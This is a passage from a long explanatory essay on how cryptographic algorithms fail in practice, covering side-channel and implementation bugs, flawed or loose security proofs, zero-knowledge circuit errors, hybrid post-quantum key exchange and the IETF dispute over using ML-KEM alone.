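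The objection did not apply to the next attack, which broke the disk encryption built into Linux. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009), the full version of a 2006 paper, describes a program that needed no special privileges. The program filled the cache with its own data, wrote to the encrypted disk, then timed how long it took to read its own data again. Slow reads showed which parts of the cache AES had used. The program recovered the full key from 800 writes, with 65 milliseconds of measurements and three seconds of analysis. Bernstein's program had found nothing on the same system in ten hours. The attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine, but this is a weaker barrier now that many companies rent space on machines they share with strangers.

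Bernstein recommended abandoning any cipher that needs S-boxes for speed, because AES without tables was "painfully slow". This proved too pessimistic. In 2009 Emilia Käsper and Schwabe published a fast AES program without table lookups, and from 2010 Intel built AES instructions into its processors. A less popular cipher might not have received as much work on its software and hardware.

### A bug in the SHA-3 code

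Keccak avoids the cache problem because its rounds need no tables, but the code its designers submitted in January 2011 had an integer overflow bug. Programs often pass a long message to a hash function in pieces. The code added the number of bytes already waiting to the length of the next piece and stored the sum as a 32-bit number, which returns to zero at 2^32. If one byte was waiting and the next piece was 2^32 − 1 bytes long (about four gigabytes), the sum came out as zero. A check meant to limit the amount of data then let it through, and the program wrote far beyond the memory set aside for it.

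The programming languages Python and PHP adopted this code. Nicky Mouha found the bug (CVE-2022-37454) in 2022. He and Christopher Celi of NIST made a file that let an attacker run any program on the computer that hashed it. They could also find inputs with a chosen fingerprint, which should be infeasible, but this worked only on the faulty code. The bug went unnoticed for more than eleven years, probably because few people test a hash function on four gigabytes at once.

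In 2018, Mouha and three colleagues tested the other SHA-3 submissions and found bugs in 41 of 86 reference implementations. One bug affected every submitted implementation of the finalist BLAKE and made it easy to alter a message without changing its fingerprint. It went unnoticed for seven years while cryptanalysts studied BLAKE's design in depth.

### Constant-time code that was not constant

Programmers now try to write constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on any secret. Kyber's designers intended their reference code to be constant-time. To decrypt a message, Kyber rounds each of a series of secret numbers to a zero or a one, and the code did this by dividing by 3,329. Many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others, so the running time could leak information about the secret numbers. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions,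 usually replace such a division with a multiplication, so the leak appeared only with certain compilers and settings.

Researchers at the company Cryspen noticed the division in late 2023, more than a year after NIST had chosen Kyber, and others soon found a second one. The two flaws are known as KyberSlash. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small, cheap computer, one revealed the private key within minutes and the other within a few hours.

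The Hertzbleed attack, which Yingchen Wang and colleagues announced in June 2022, works even if every instruction takes a fixed number of processor cycles. Modern processors slow their clocks when they use too much power, and the power they use depends on the data. The researchers sent chosen messages to a server running SIKE. If two neighbouring bits of the key differed, the computation kept producing zeros, which use less power, so the server replied slightly sooner. The attack recovered the whole key in 36 hours from Cloudflare's implementation and 89 hours from Microsoft's. Both companies could block it by rejecting such messages, but six weeks later Castryck and Decru broke the SIKE algorithm itself.

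### How the criteria changed

In its 2016 call for post-quantum algorithms, NIST favoured schemes that designers could protect against side channels with little loss of performance. It also considered speed measurements of constant-time code more meaningful than those of unprotected code. CAESAR listed constant running time as a desirable property for its fast ciphers. In the last round of NIST's lightweight cryptography contest, outside laboratories measured how much protected implementations of the finalists leaked.

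These criteria favour designs that are easy to implement safely, but cannot ensure that programmers do so. Defences can also be incomplete. Masking, for example, protects against power measurements by splitting each secret into random shares and computing on the shares separately, but Cloudflare notes that masked code can still leak where it creates or recombines the shares. In 2023, researchers used machine learning to read secrets from the power use of a device running Kyber. They had not found a weakness in the algorithm, despite a headline that AI had helped crack it.

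### Bernstein's forecast for ML-DSA

ML-DSA, the standardised version of Dilithium, illustrates why ordinary tests miss some serious bugs. Each signature contains numbers of the form

z = c·s + y

where c is public, s is part of the private key, and y is fresh random data that hides c·s. In both official programs submitted in 2017, two pieces of code were in the wrong order, so each random number in y appeared twice in a row. The signatures were still valid, and any correct program accepted them. NIST required submitters to include known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with stored results, but these did not catch the mistake. The faster program had started as a copy of the slower one, so both produced the same wrong output.

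In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (June 2026), Bernstein put the same mistake into ML-DSA to see how much damage it could do. Subtracting neighbouring numbers in a signature cancels y and leaves only equations about s. One signature gives 128 equations for each group of 256 unknowns, so two signatures are usually enough to solve for all of them. His program took under a second to recover enough of the private key to forge signatures, and it succeeded in all 50 trials. A second attack, on signatures that reused y for different messages, was about as fast. Sony had made that mistake with another signature scheme in the PlayStation 3.

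He then estimated how often severe bugs will reach users. His main source is a 2021 study in which Jenny Blessing, Michael Specter and Daniel Weitzner examined 312 vulnerabilities reported in eight cryptographic libraries between 2010 and 2020.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New ML-DSA code | 100,000–200,000 lines | 50 libraries with 2,000–4,000 lines each |
| Vulnerabilities at release | About 100 | 0.45–1.19 per 1,000 lines in two older libraries |
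| Share that are severe | 1 in 8 | Cryptographic vulnerabilities in the 2021 study |
| Libraries with a severe flaw at release | 1 in 4 | Two vulnerabilities per library, one in eight severe |
| Severe flaws repaired each year | 20% | Average lifetime of about five years |
| Keys open to forgery in 2027 | 18% | Half the libraries released in 2025, half in 2026 |

For Ed25519, an older signature scheme that he helped design, Bernstein puts the 2027 figure at 1.6%. Ed25519 software has been in wide use for over a decade, and he found public records of only one or possibly two severe flaws in it.

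The 18% is a rough forecast and may well be too high. Only 27% of the vulnerabilities in the 2021 study were cryptographic, and many of the rest were memory errors. If new ML-DSA code has only cryptographic flaws, the share of libraries with a severe flaw at release falls from 25% to about 7%. The forecast also gives all libraries equal weight, although a few closely watched ones will probably produce most of the keys. Since the original Dilithium bug, Bernstein has found eight vulnerability records that mention Dilithium or ML-DSA, and he considers none of them severe. He argues that the software is too new for this to mean much, and suggests comparing his forecast with the record in five years.

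AI could increase the number of implementation flaws by writing buggy code faster, or reduce it by finding more of the bugs. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model found implementation errors in several major cryptographic libraries.

### Missing constraints in proof software

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. SNARKs are a popular type whose proofs are short and quick to check. To use one, a programmer turns the statement into a list of equations, called a circuit. The proof shows that the prover knows numbers that satisfy all the equations.

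If the programmer forgets an equation, or constraint, the prover may be able to prove something false. Suppose a circuit has to set b to 1 if x is zero and to 0 otherwise. Two equations are enough:

b = 1 − x·t

x·b = 0

The prover chooses the helper number t. An honest prover with x = 5 uses t = 1/5, which gives b = 0. Without the second equation, a dishonest prover could choose t = 0, get b = 1, and prove that 5 is zero. Honest provers get the same results with or without the second equation, so tests that use only honest provers don't show that it is missing.

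In 2019 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service for anonymous cryptocurrency payments, found a mistake of this kind in a circuit they used. One line assigned a value without adding the required constraint. Anyone who noticed could have withdrawn money they had never deposited. The developers used the flaw to move their users' money to safety.

A 2024 survey by Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues covered 141 SNARK vulnerabilities from audits, public disclosures and bug trackers. Ninety-nine were in circuits, and missing constraints caused about 96% of those. The other 42 were in compilers, in the code that creates and checks proofs, and in the surrounding applications. These figures show which mistakes people report most often, but not what share of circuits is faulty, because many projects never publish an audit.

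Programmers can avoid writing circuits by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, but every program then depends on the zkVM's own circuit. In 2025 Christoph Hochrainer and colleagues tested six zkVMs by corrupting the computation, as a dishonest prover might, and checking whether the verifier still accepted the proof. They found eleven bugs in three of the six, including one in the RISC Zero system that earlier audits had missed and that earned a $50,000 reward. RISC Zero also disclosed in June 2025 that a missing constraint let a prover make the machine treat two different inputs to an instruction as the same, so a prover could produce an accepted proof that, for example, 100 divided by 5 was 1.

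### What formal verification leaves unproved

The most ambitious response to such bugs is formal verification, in which programmers write a mathematical proof that the code matches a specification and a computer checks the proof. Unlike a test, the proof can cover every possible input. A proof that covered inputs of any length would rule out the SHA-3 bug. Cryspen's researchers found the first KyberSlash flaw while building a verified version of Kyber.

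But Cryspen's own library, libcrux, which it advertised as formally verified, had two vulnerabilities in its ML-DSA code. According to Bernstein, Nadim Kobeissi reported them in 2026. They could let an attacker alter an existing signature or make two verifiers disagree about one, but not forge a signature on a new message. Bernstein adds that almost none of the ML-DSA libraries he looked at even claim to be verified.

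A proof applies only to the code it covers, and it assumes that the specification is right and that the compiler and processor behave as expected. For example, a proof that code runs in constant time usually relies on a list of instructions assumed to take the same time for all inputs. Hertzbleed showed that the time can depend on the input even when the number of processor cycles is constant.

Some tools can prove that a circuit's inputs allow only one output. Such a tool would catch the missing equation in the zero test, because x = 5 would allow both b = 0 and b = 1. It would not catch a circuit that correctly checks the wrong claim, such as one that tests whether a number is below 1,000 when the two parties had agreed on 100.

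## Whether security proofs can replace years of attack

Formal verification can show that a program matches its specification. Cryptographers also write proofs about the specification itself, to show that nobody could break a scheme that runs exactly as designed. If these proofs were enough, standards bodies would not need to wait for years of failed attacks.

### What a security proof establishes

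A security proof shows that if nobody can efficiently solve a problem X, and attackers can do only what a model M allows, then nobody can break scheme S. The proof is usually a reduction, a method that would turn any successful attack on S into a way of solving X.

The cr.yp.to blog gives an example of a reduction in elliptic-curve cryptography, where a user picks a secret number s and publishes the point sG, with G a fixed point on the curve. Suppose an attacker has a machine that finds the secret number behind random points. To find the s behind one particular point sG, the attacker picks a random number r and gives the machine sG + rG, which is a random point. The machine returns s + r, and subtracting r gives s. So if even one point on the curve is hard to attack, random points must be hard too.

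Most reductions are less efficient than this one. If solving X through the reduction takes L times as much work as the attack on S, and X has x bits of security, the proof guarantees only x − log₂ L bits for S. Cryptographers call a proof tight if L is small and loose if L is large.

The model specifies what attackers can see and do, for example whether they can send altered messages and watch how the recipient reacts. It may also replace a component, such as a hash function, with an idealised version. A proof gives no assurance in four cases, all of which have happened: X turns out to be easy, the reasoning contains a mistake, L is too large for the parameters in use, or real attackers can do something the model leaves out.

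### Correct proofs with failed assumptions

Nobody has found a mistake in SIKE's security proof. But the proof depended on a problem specific to SIDH and its variants being hard, and Castryck and Decru solved that problem.

Ideal lattices, the structured lattices with the most symmetry, had much wider support. In 2012 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved that ring-LWE, a problem used in many lattice schemes, is hard if the hardest problems on ideal lattices are, and they called this guarantee "very strong". Attacks on ideal lattices then improved for years. Craig Gentry's 2009 scheme for computing on encrypted data uses ideal lattices, and in 2025 Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song gave the details of a fast quantum attack on its standard version.

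According to the cr.yp.to blog, no expert would now recommend ideal lattices as a basis for security. The quantum attack doesn't cover all ideal lattices, and ring-LWE itself remains unbroken, but the 2012 theorem is no longer much of a reason to trust ring-LWE. NewHope, Kyber's predecessor, had cited this kind of evidence. Kyber's designers moved to lattices with somewhat less symmetry, partly because these attacks had progressed.

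### Wrong proofs: OCB2 and KINDI

OCB2, published in 2004, uses a block cipher such as AES to encrypt long messages and detect tampering. Its designer, Phillip Rogaway, gave a proof that breaking OCB2 would require breaking the cipher, and ISO included it in a standard in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) described how an attacker who sees the encryption of a single, largely known message can then forge another. They noted that people had trusted OCB2 because of its proofs.

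For each message, OCB2 creates a secret mask L. Let E be the block cipher with the user's key and λ a block that encodes the number 128, the length of a full block. Multiplication follows the rules of a finite number system in which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. The simplest forgery works as follows:

1. The attacker gets the user to encrypt two blocks, λ and M. OCB2 masks ordinary blocks before and after encryption, so the first becomes C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ λ). It treats the last block differently and outputs C₂ = M ⊕ E(4L ⊕ λ).
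2. The attacker sends the recipient the single block C₁ ⊕ λ. The recipient treats it as a last block, XORs it with E(2L ⊕ λ), and gets the message 2L ⊕ λ.
3. The recipient checks for tampering by computing E(6L ⊕ message). This equals E(4L ⊕ λ), which the attacker already knows, because it is M ⊕ C₂.

OCB2's security proof relied on a theorem about masked ciphers that holds only if nobody uses the same mask for both an ordinary block and a last block. The forgery breaks this condition by making the recipient use the mask 2L for a last block after the sender has used it for an ordinary one. In slides about the attack, Minematsu traced the mistake to the step of the proof that applies the theorem to OCB2.

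The 2018 attack let outsiders forge messages but not read them. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) described attacks that did both, and the ISO committee responsible for the standard issued a public warning in January 2019. The attacks do not exploit any weakness in AES. OCB3, the next version, avoids OCB2's flaw, but its proof also had an unstated condition. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* shows that the condition can fail when the nonce, the number that distinguishes one message from the next, is too short, and that users then lose all protection until they change the key.

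An AI system found a similar mistake in 2026. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model broke KINDI, a lattice-based KEM that NIST had dropped after the first post-quantum round. A KEM has to withstand attackers who send altered ciphertexts (encrypted messages) and watch what happens. Designers usually add the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, in which the recipient encrypts the decrypted message again and rejects the ciphertext if the two don't match. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time. They justified the omission by claiming, in a lemma (an intermediate result in a proof), that only one ciphertext can produce any given shared key.

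The lemma is false, because a slightly altered ciphertext can produce the same key. An attacker can work out the private key by observing which alterations change the resulting key. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported the mistake in the more than eight years since KINDI was published, though few people had reason to examine the scheme after NIST rejected it.

The flaws in OCB2 and in HMQV, a key exchange, both came from attempts to make the scheme faster. In OCB2, the flaw came from performance changes to the first version of OCB. A wrong proof does the most harm when designers use it to justify removing a safeguard, as happened with HMQV. In 2005 its designer dropped a check on public keys because his proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Alfred Menezes then found a gap in the proof and attacks that the check would have prevented.

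### Proofs too loose for the parameters in use

FrodoKEM, a lattice-based KEM with a reputation for caution, shows how looseness can matter. To encrypt with its smallest version, the sender picks a random 128-bit value and derives all the other random numbers from it with a hash function. An attacker can guess a value, encrypt it the same way, and compare the result with every ciphertext sent to the same public key. With one ciphertext, this takes about 2^128 guesses. With 2^40 ciphertexts, about a trillion, one of them should match after

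2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 guesses.

The imaginary data centre described earlier would need about 10,000 years, even at one guess per operation. Specialised hardware would be faster, and according to the cr.yp.to blog, a large organisation could feasibly carry out the attack today. The attack disproved one of FrodoKEM's official security claims. The designers have since renamed the attacked version "ephemeral", for short-lived keys, and published a revised one. A year before the attack, the NTRU Prime Risk-Management Team (2021), from a rival submission, had listed deriving random numbers this way as a risk that theorems did not rule out for four of seven lattice KEMs.

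Other theorems do not cover the sizes in use. Supporters of lattice-based schemes often cite proofs, like the elliptic-curve one above, that random instances are as hard as the hardest ones, but the lattice proofs need much larger dimensions. Peikert claimed in 2021 that a dimension of 1,460 was enough, but Joel Gärtner showed in 2023 that this rested on a mistake. Gärtner's own proof needs well over 10,000, while ML-KEM (standardised Kyber) uses at most 1,024.

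Kyber's designers also describe one of their main reductions as "non-tight", but don't calculate how much security it loses. PQShield (2026), a company that sells post-quantum cryptography, considers the looser reductions for quantum attackers good enough to justify confidence in ML-KEM. Nobody has published an attack that exploits the gap. The gap may exist only because cryptographers haven't found a better proof, but FrodoKEM's gap could have been explained the same way before somebody exploited it.

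### A hash function in place of the verifier

The models used in security proofs usually leave out side channels and often idealise hash functions. This idealisation matters most for proofs that a computation was done correctly.

Many of these proof systems start as a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover claims that a polynomial p describes the result of a computation. The verifier does not have the resources to compute the true polynomial, q, but can check its value at a single random point r. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if r comes from a range of 2^128 numbers, a false claim almost never passes. This works only if the prover has to commit to p before learning r. A prover who knew r in advance could claim p(x) = q(x) + x − r, which is wrong everywhere except at r.

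In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested replacing the verifier's random choice with the output of a hash function. The prover hashes p and uses the result as r. Any change to p also changes r, so the prover still can't easily fit one to the other. Anyone can then check the proof without talking to the prover. But a dishonest prover can now make repeated attempts in private. If false claims pass one time in 2^40, a prover answering a live verifier will almost certainly get caught, but one using a hash function can try a trillion polynomials and publish the one that passes.

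Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform usually assume a random oracle, an ideal hash function that returns a random output for each new input. Real designs can break this assumption by accident. The post-quantum candidate DAGS needed three independent random oracles, but its specification used one hash function for all three and didn't require anything to keep them separate. Fluri and colleagues found that a program could follow the specification and still leak what the designers had meant to hide.

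A more basic difference is that a real hash function is a short program, so other programs can run it. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this to attack a popular proof system based on the GKR protocol. They wrote a program that runs the Fiat–Shamir hash, so it can predict the verifier's challenge and prepare values that make a false claim pass. For any program and any false output, they can construct a second program that behaves identically to the first, along with a proof the verifier accepts that the second program produced the false output. Changing the hash function does not prevent the attack, because they can write a new program for the new hash.

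Earlier examples of this kind mostly used protocols that researchers had designed to fail. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) concludes that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* says the new example is still "highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks to follow, but the example rules out a general proof that the transform is safe. The danger is greatest when the prover supplies the program, because a verifier who tests only the program's behaviour would not notice the trick.

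### The proximity-gap conjectures

Some widely used proof systems need only a hash function and error-correcting codes. In FRI, the best-known method of this kind, the prover commits to a long table of numbers and claims that they are the values of a low-degree polynomial. Tables of such values make up a Reed–Solomon code. The verifier checks a few random entries. If a fraction δ of the table is wrong, k checks all miss the errors with probability (1 − δ)^k.

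To save work, the verifier tests a random mixture of many tables instead of testing each one. This is safe only if mixing doesn't hide the errors. Proximity-gap theorems guarantee that it almost never does, as long as δ is small enough. Let ρ be the fraction of a table's entries needed to determine the polynomial. Mathematicians had proved the guarantee for δ up to 1 − √ρ and conjectured that it holds nearly up to 1 − ρ.

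With ρ = 1/4, the proven limit is 1/2 and the conjectured limit is 3/4. To reduce the chance of missing an error to 2^−128, the verifier needs 128 checks under the theorem but only 64 under the conjecture, so some designers relied on the conjecture to get shorter proofs.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved the strongest versions of the conjecture, including those behind FRI's successors STIR and WHIR. zkSecurity lists two other papers from the same period that also disproved them. These results show that the guarantee fails close to the conjectured limit, but they do not show how to forge a proof in a working system.

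Crites and Stewart proposed slightly weaker conjectures. For systems that calculate with 31-bit numbers, these lower the limit by about three percentage points, so the example would need about 70 checks instead of 64. In most real systems, proofs would grow by an estimated 10–15%. Designers who rely only on theorems still need 128 checks.

Below the proven limit, another result from that November reduced the bound on the number of unlucky mixtures from roughly n² to roughly n, where n is the length of the table. For a table with a million entries, that improves this part of the guarantee by about 20 bits. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved nearly the best possible gaps for some other codes, which gives designers an alternative to the disproved conjecture. The Ethereum Foundation has opened a public contest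 with $1 million for settling the remaining questions about this assumption.

### How much a proof should count

Menezes and Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, have criticised reliance on proofs since 2004. They argue that calling a conditional result a "proof" overstates what it guarantees, and that loose reductions and mistakes often go unnoticed. They have collected many examples, including attacks that exploit loose reductions.

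Defenders of security proofs point to attacks that proofs would have prevented. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher decrypted messages protected by RSA without factoring the modulus. He sent about a million altered ciphertexts to a server and noted which it rejected as badly formatted. A proof reducing security to the RSA problem, in a model that allowed such queries, would have ruled out this attack and all others of its kind, including unknown ones. The Fujisaki–Okamoto transform offers similar protection, and KINDI would have resisted Mythos 5's attack if its designers had used the transform.

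Bernstein finds the evidence for and against security proofs weak. Defenders rely on isolated anecdotes, while critics list failed "provably secure" schemes without comparing them with schemes that had no proof. He also argues that requiring a proof means little unless somebody decides which assumptions are acceptable, since anyone can prove a scheme secure by assuming that it is.

A correct reduction lets a new scheme benefit from the years people have spent attacking its underlying assumption. A scheme whose security provably depends only on AES benefits from more than 25 years of cryptanalysis. SIKE's proof gave it much less, because hardly anyone had attacked its underlying problem for reasons unrelated to SIKE. Proofs can therefore reduce the number of assumptions that need years of attack, but the remaining ones still have to go through it.

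Reductions also help attackers find new targets. An attacker can add a random rG to generate many related points and look for two that match, which finds the secret in about √N steps, where N is the number of possible keys. In August 2026 Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng published a proof that Module-LWE, the problem behind ML-KEM, is equivalent for quantum computers to a new version of a known problem about hidden patterns. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM’s Foundation a New Quantum* (2026) calls this a new target for quantum cryptanalysts.

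Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the original hidden-pattern problem. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that within days Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that the algorithm cannot work, no matter how anyone repairs its analysis. From the reduction, experts could tell which result mattered and why, which is what defenders hope for.

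### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or stated assumptions. It would probably have caught the mistake in OCB2's proof, because Rogaway would have had to show that the masks met the theorem's condition. It would also have rejected any attempted proof of KINDI's lemma.

A proof assistant can't check whether a theorem states the right property. Symbolic Software (2026), whose founder had reported the earlier flaws in libcrux, found three more bugs in the library's verified code. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. The developers had recently written that nobody had found any bugs in the verified code. In November 2025, libcrux's ML-DSA code had also produced different keys from the same starting value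 on two kinds of computer, which Symbolic Software traced to a fallback routine outside the verified code.

A formally verified proof does not necessarily have the security implications that people attribute to it, as Knodel (2026) pointed out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by its Claude models, for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its main claims came with machine-checked proofs in Lean 4. The theorem describes how the algorithm's work grows as the lattices get larger, which does not support the rumours before the release that internet encryption was about to fail. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports an outside group's preliminary estimate that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not break the smallest versions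 of either standard.

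## Combining algorithms and replacing them after a late break

Public attack and security proofs both leave some chance that an algorithm will fail after millions of devices have adopted it. Designers can prepare by combining the new algorithm with an older one, so that an attacker must break both, and by making algorithms easy to replace.

### How a hybrid key exchange works

A hybrid combines two algorithms and stays secure as long as either one does. The usual hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM-768, the middle size of standardised Kyber, with X25519, an older key exchange on the elliptic curve Curve25519. The message sizes below come from *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026).

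1. The browser creates a fresh key pair for each algorithm and sends both public keys, 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 for X25519.
2. The server uses the ML-KEM key to create a secret s₁ and a 1,088-byte ciphertext that carries it. It also creates its own X25519 key pair and combines it with the browser's public key to get another secret, s₂. It sends back the ciphertext and its 32-byte X25519 public key.
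3. The browser recovers s₁ from the ciphertext and computes s₂ from the server's public key.
4. Both sides compute the key H(s₁, s₂, transcript), where H is built from a hash function and the transcript is a record of the messages they have exchanged.

An attacker who completely breaks ML-KEM learns s₁, but H mixes the two secrets so that the key still looks random to anyone without s₂. To get s₂, the attacker must also break X25519, which takes about 2^128 operations with the best published attack on ordinary computers. The same reasoning applies if X25519 breaks and ML-KEM does not.

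An attacker who has broken one half may be able to alter its ciphertext without changing the secret inside, as with KINDI. If the key depended only on s₁ and s₂, the recipient would then get the same key from a message the sender never sent. Hashing the transcript as well prevents this, because the key changes whenever anyone alters a message. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that their security analysis depends on the transcript hash, so joining two secrets in the same way may be unsafe in other protocols.

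NIST covers these constructions in SP 800-227, its recommendations for using KEMs. Moody (2025) announced the document that September in *SP 800-227 is published*. NIST encourages designers to combine secrets in a way that preserves each KEM's protection against altered ciphertexts. Mattsson replied that NIST should require this after 2035, when it plans to disallow RSA and elliptic curves, because a careless hybrid could then be weaker than ML-KEM alone.

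### How much the second algorithm helps

Suppose each algorithm has a 10% chance of being broken in the next 20 years. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that 4 of each algorithm's 10 percentage points come from a shared cause that breaks both at once. The chance that both fail becomes

0.04 + 0.96 × (0.06 / 0.96)² ≈ 4.4%

This is over four times the independent figure, but still less than half the risk of relying on one algorithm.

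A bad random number generator is one such shared cause. In ML-KEM, the browser recovers the exact random value the server used. If the server's generator has a flaw like Dual EC's, a malicious browser could use this value to work out the generator's state and then predict both secrets in other people's connections.

A large quantum computer would break X25519, leaving its hybrid with ML-KEM only as strong as ML-KEM alone. X25519 therefore helps against attacks on ML-KEM that run on ordinary computers, but not against a quantum attack, such as a much improved version of the one Anthropic released in November 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* reports that, after that release, a panel of independent cryptographers recommended combining algorithms with different mathematical foundations. A hybrid of ML-KEM and the code-based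 HQC would protect better against quantum attacks, but its messages would be larger.

### The browser trial that included SIKE

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested hybrid key exchange with users of a test version of Chrome. One group connected to Cloudflare using X25519 combined with the smallest version of SIKE, another used X25519 combined with a lattice-based KEM, and a control group used X25519 alone. SIKE was slower for most users, although its small messages helped on the slowest connections.

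Anyone who had recorded the SIKE connections could attack them after July 2022. Each connection used a fresh key, so the attacker would have to repeat the attack for each one, but at 22 seconds per key, a single processor core could recover the SIKE secrets of a million connections in about eight months. The attacker would still need the X25519 secrets, and nobody has published a way to get them. If Google and Cloudflare had used SIKE alone, an attacker could now read all of the recorded traffic.

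SIKE was included in the hybrid to protect recorded traffic from future quantum computers, and that protection was lost when SIKE was broken. Anyone who kept the recordings now needs only a quantum computer that can break X25519, so the users ended up about as safe as the control group.

### The hybrid in use today

The hybrid with ML-KEM is now common. Cloudflare (2026) reported in April that post-quantum cryptography protected more than two-thirds of the human-generated TLS traffic reaching its network. In December, Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* put the share of Firefox's connections at 52%. Mozilla's figure is probably lower because many servers outside Cloudflare do not support ML-KEM yet.

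The older half of a hybrid may also be at risk, although people usually expect the new half to fail first. By early December 2026 the NSA was urging a faster move to post-quantum algorithms, because technology companies had told the government about undisclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Mozilla's cryptographers assume that a well-resourced state may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. According to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reads the advisory as a possible reason to abandon Curve25519 and a similar curve, P-256, sooner. Nobody has confirmed a break of either curve. If Curve25519 were broken, ML-KEM would still protect hybrid connections, but connections using X25519 alone would be unprotected.

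### The dispute over using ML-KEM alone

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has debated since 2025 whether to publish a specification for ML-KEM without X25519. The draft *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) gives three reasons for such a specification: regulations that require a single post-quantum algorithm, smaller messages or less computation, and simplicity. The NSA, whose rules for national security systems call for ML-KEM alone, has argued that hybrids add complexity and that products fail through implementation errors far more often than through broken algorithms. It also points out that users of hybrids will have to migrate again to remove the older algorithm.

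Dropping X25519 would barely shrink the messages, since it adds only 64 bytes to the 2,272 that ML-KEM-768 already needs, or less than 3%. The point about implementation errors is better, but it also supports keeping X25519, because new code tends to have the most errors. The cr.yp.to blog lists a third timing leak in Kyber's reference software besides the two KyberSlash flaws. In a hybrid, X25519 would keep the traffic secret even if such a leak revealed the ML-KEM key, though not if a memory error exposed both secrets.

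Opponents also doubt that lattice cryptanalysis has settled. In *Boring cryptography, and the opposite extreme*, Bernstein (2025) cites a newly claimed attack that puts all three sizes of Kyber 3.5 to 12.3 bits below their security goals. He supports the move to post-quantum algorithms but says "we shouldn't be ripping out seatbelts". Tanja Lange objects that readers will take any IETF document as an endorsement. Viktor Dukhovni disagrees. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026), he argues that the draft only explains how to use ML-KEM alone for people who choose to.

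The IETF decides by "rough consensus", which its working-group chairs judge without a formal vote. An attempt to finish the document failed in December 2025. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chairs declared rough consensus in July 2026, after a third call for comments, and put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and experts. When a European Commission official asked how they had reached that figure, they declined to release further analysis. Ivezic thinks the outcome is defensible but the counting was poorly explained. The steering group then took final comments until 13 August, after which its members were to decide, according to IESG's *Last Call* (2026).

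The draft would be an "informational" document, and the IETF's registry notes that the IETF takes no position on whether the draft's algorithms are suitable. The hybrid with X25519 has been on the standards track since August and is marked "recommended". So both camps accept that the hybrid should be the default. For traffic that must stay secret for years, the opponents have the better argument because X25519 adds so little overhead, but the news about elliptic curves could weaken that argument.

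### Replacing an algorithm

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm in a deployed system without rebuilding the system. NIST's guidance on agility advises organisations to keep an inventory of the algorithms they use and to separate cryptographic code from the applications that rely on it. TLS already supports this kind of replacement. Each key-exchange method has a number, the browser lists the numbers it supports, and the server picks one. When NIST finished the ML-KEM standard, browsers could switch from an early version of Kyber to the final one by adding a new number and later dropping the old one.

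Supporting many algorithms also gives attackers more possible weaknesses to exploit. In 2015 researchers forced browsers and servers to use 512-bit RSA keys, a leftover from the 1990s that some programs still accepted. An agile system therefore has to remove old algorithms as well as add new ones.

In June 2026 an executive order set deadlines for US federal agencies, and the White House budget office then issued detailed instructions. The table combines figures from MeriTalk, Biometric Update and Cloudflare.

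| Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, most important systems | Post-quantum key exchange | End of 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
| US agencies, remaining systems | Full migration | 2035 |
| UK organisations | Initial planning | 2028 |
| UK organisations | High-priority systems | 2031 |
| UK organisations | Full migration | 2035 |
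| Cloudflare | Full migration (its own target) | 2029 |

The US deadlines for the most important systems do not cover national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. The order also calls for a pilot migration by the end of 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

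### When replacement comes too late

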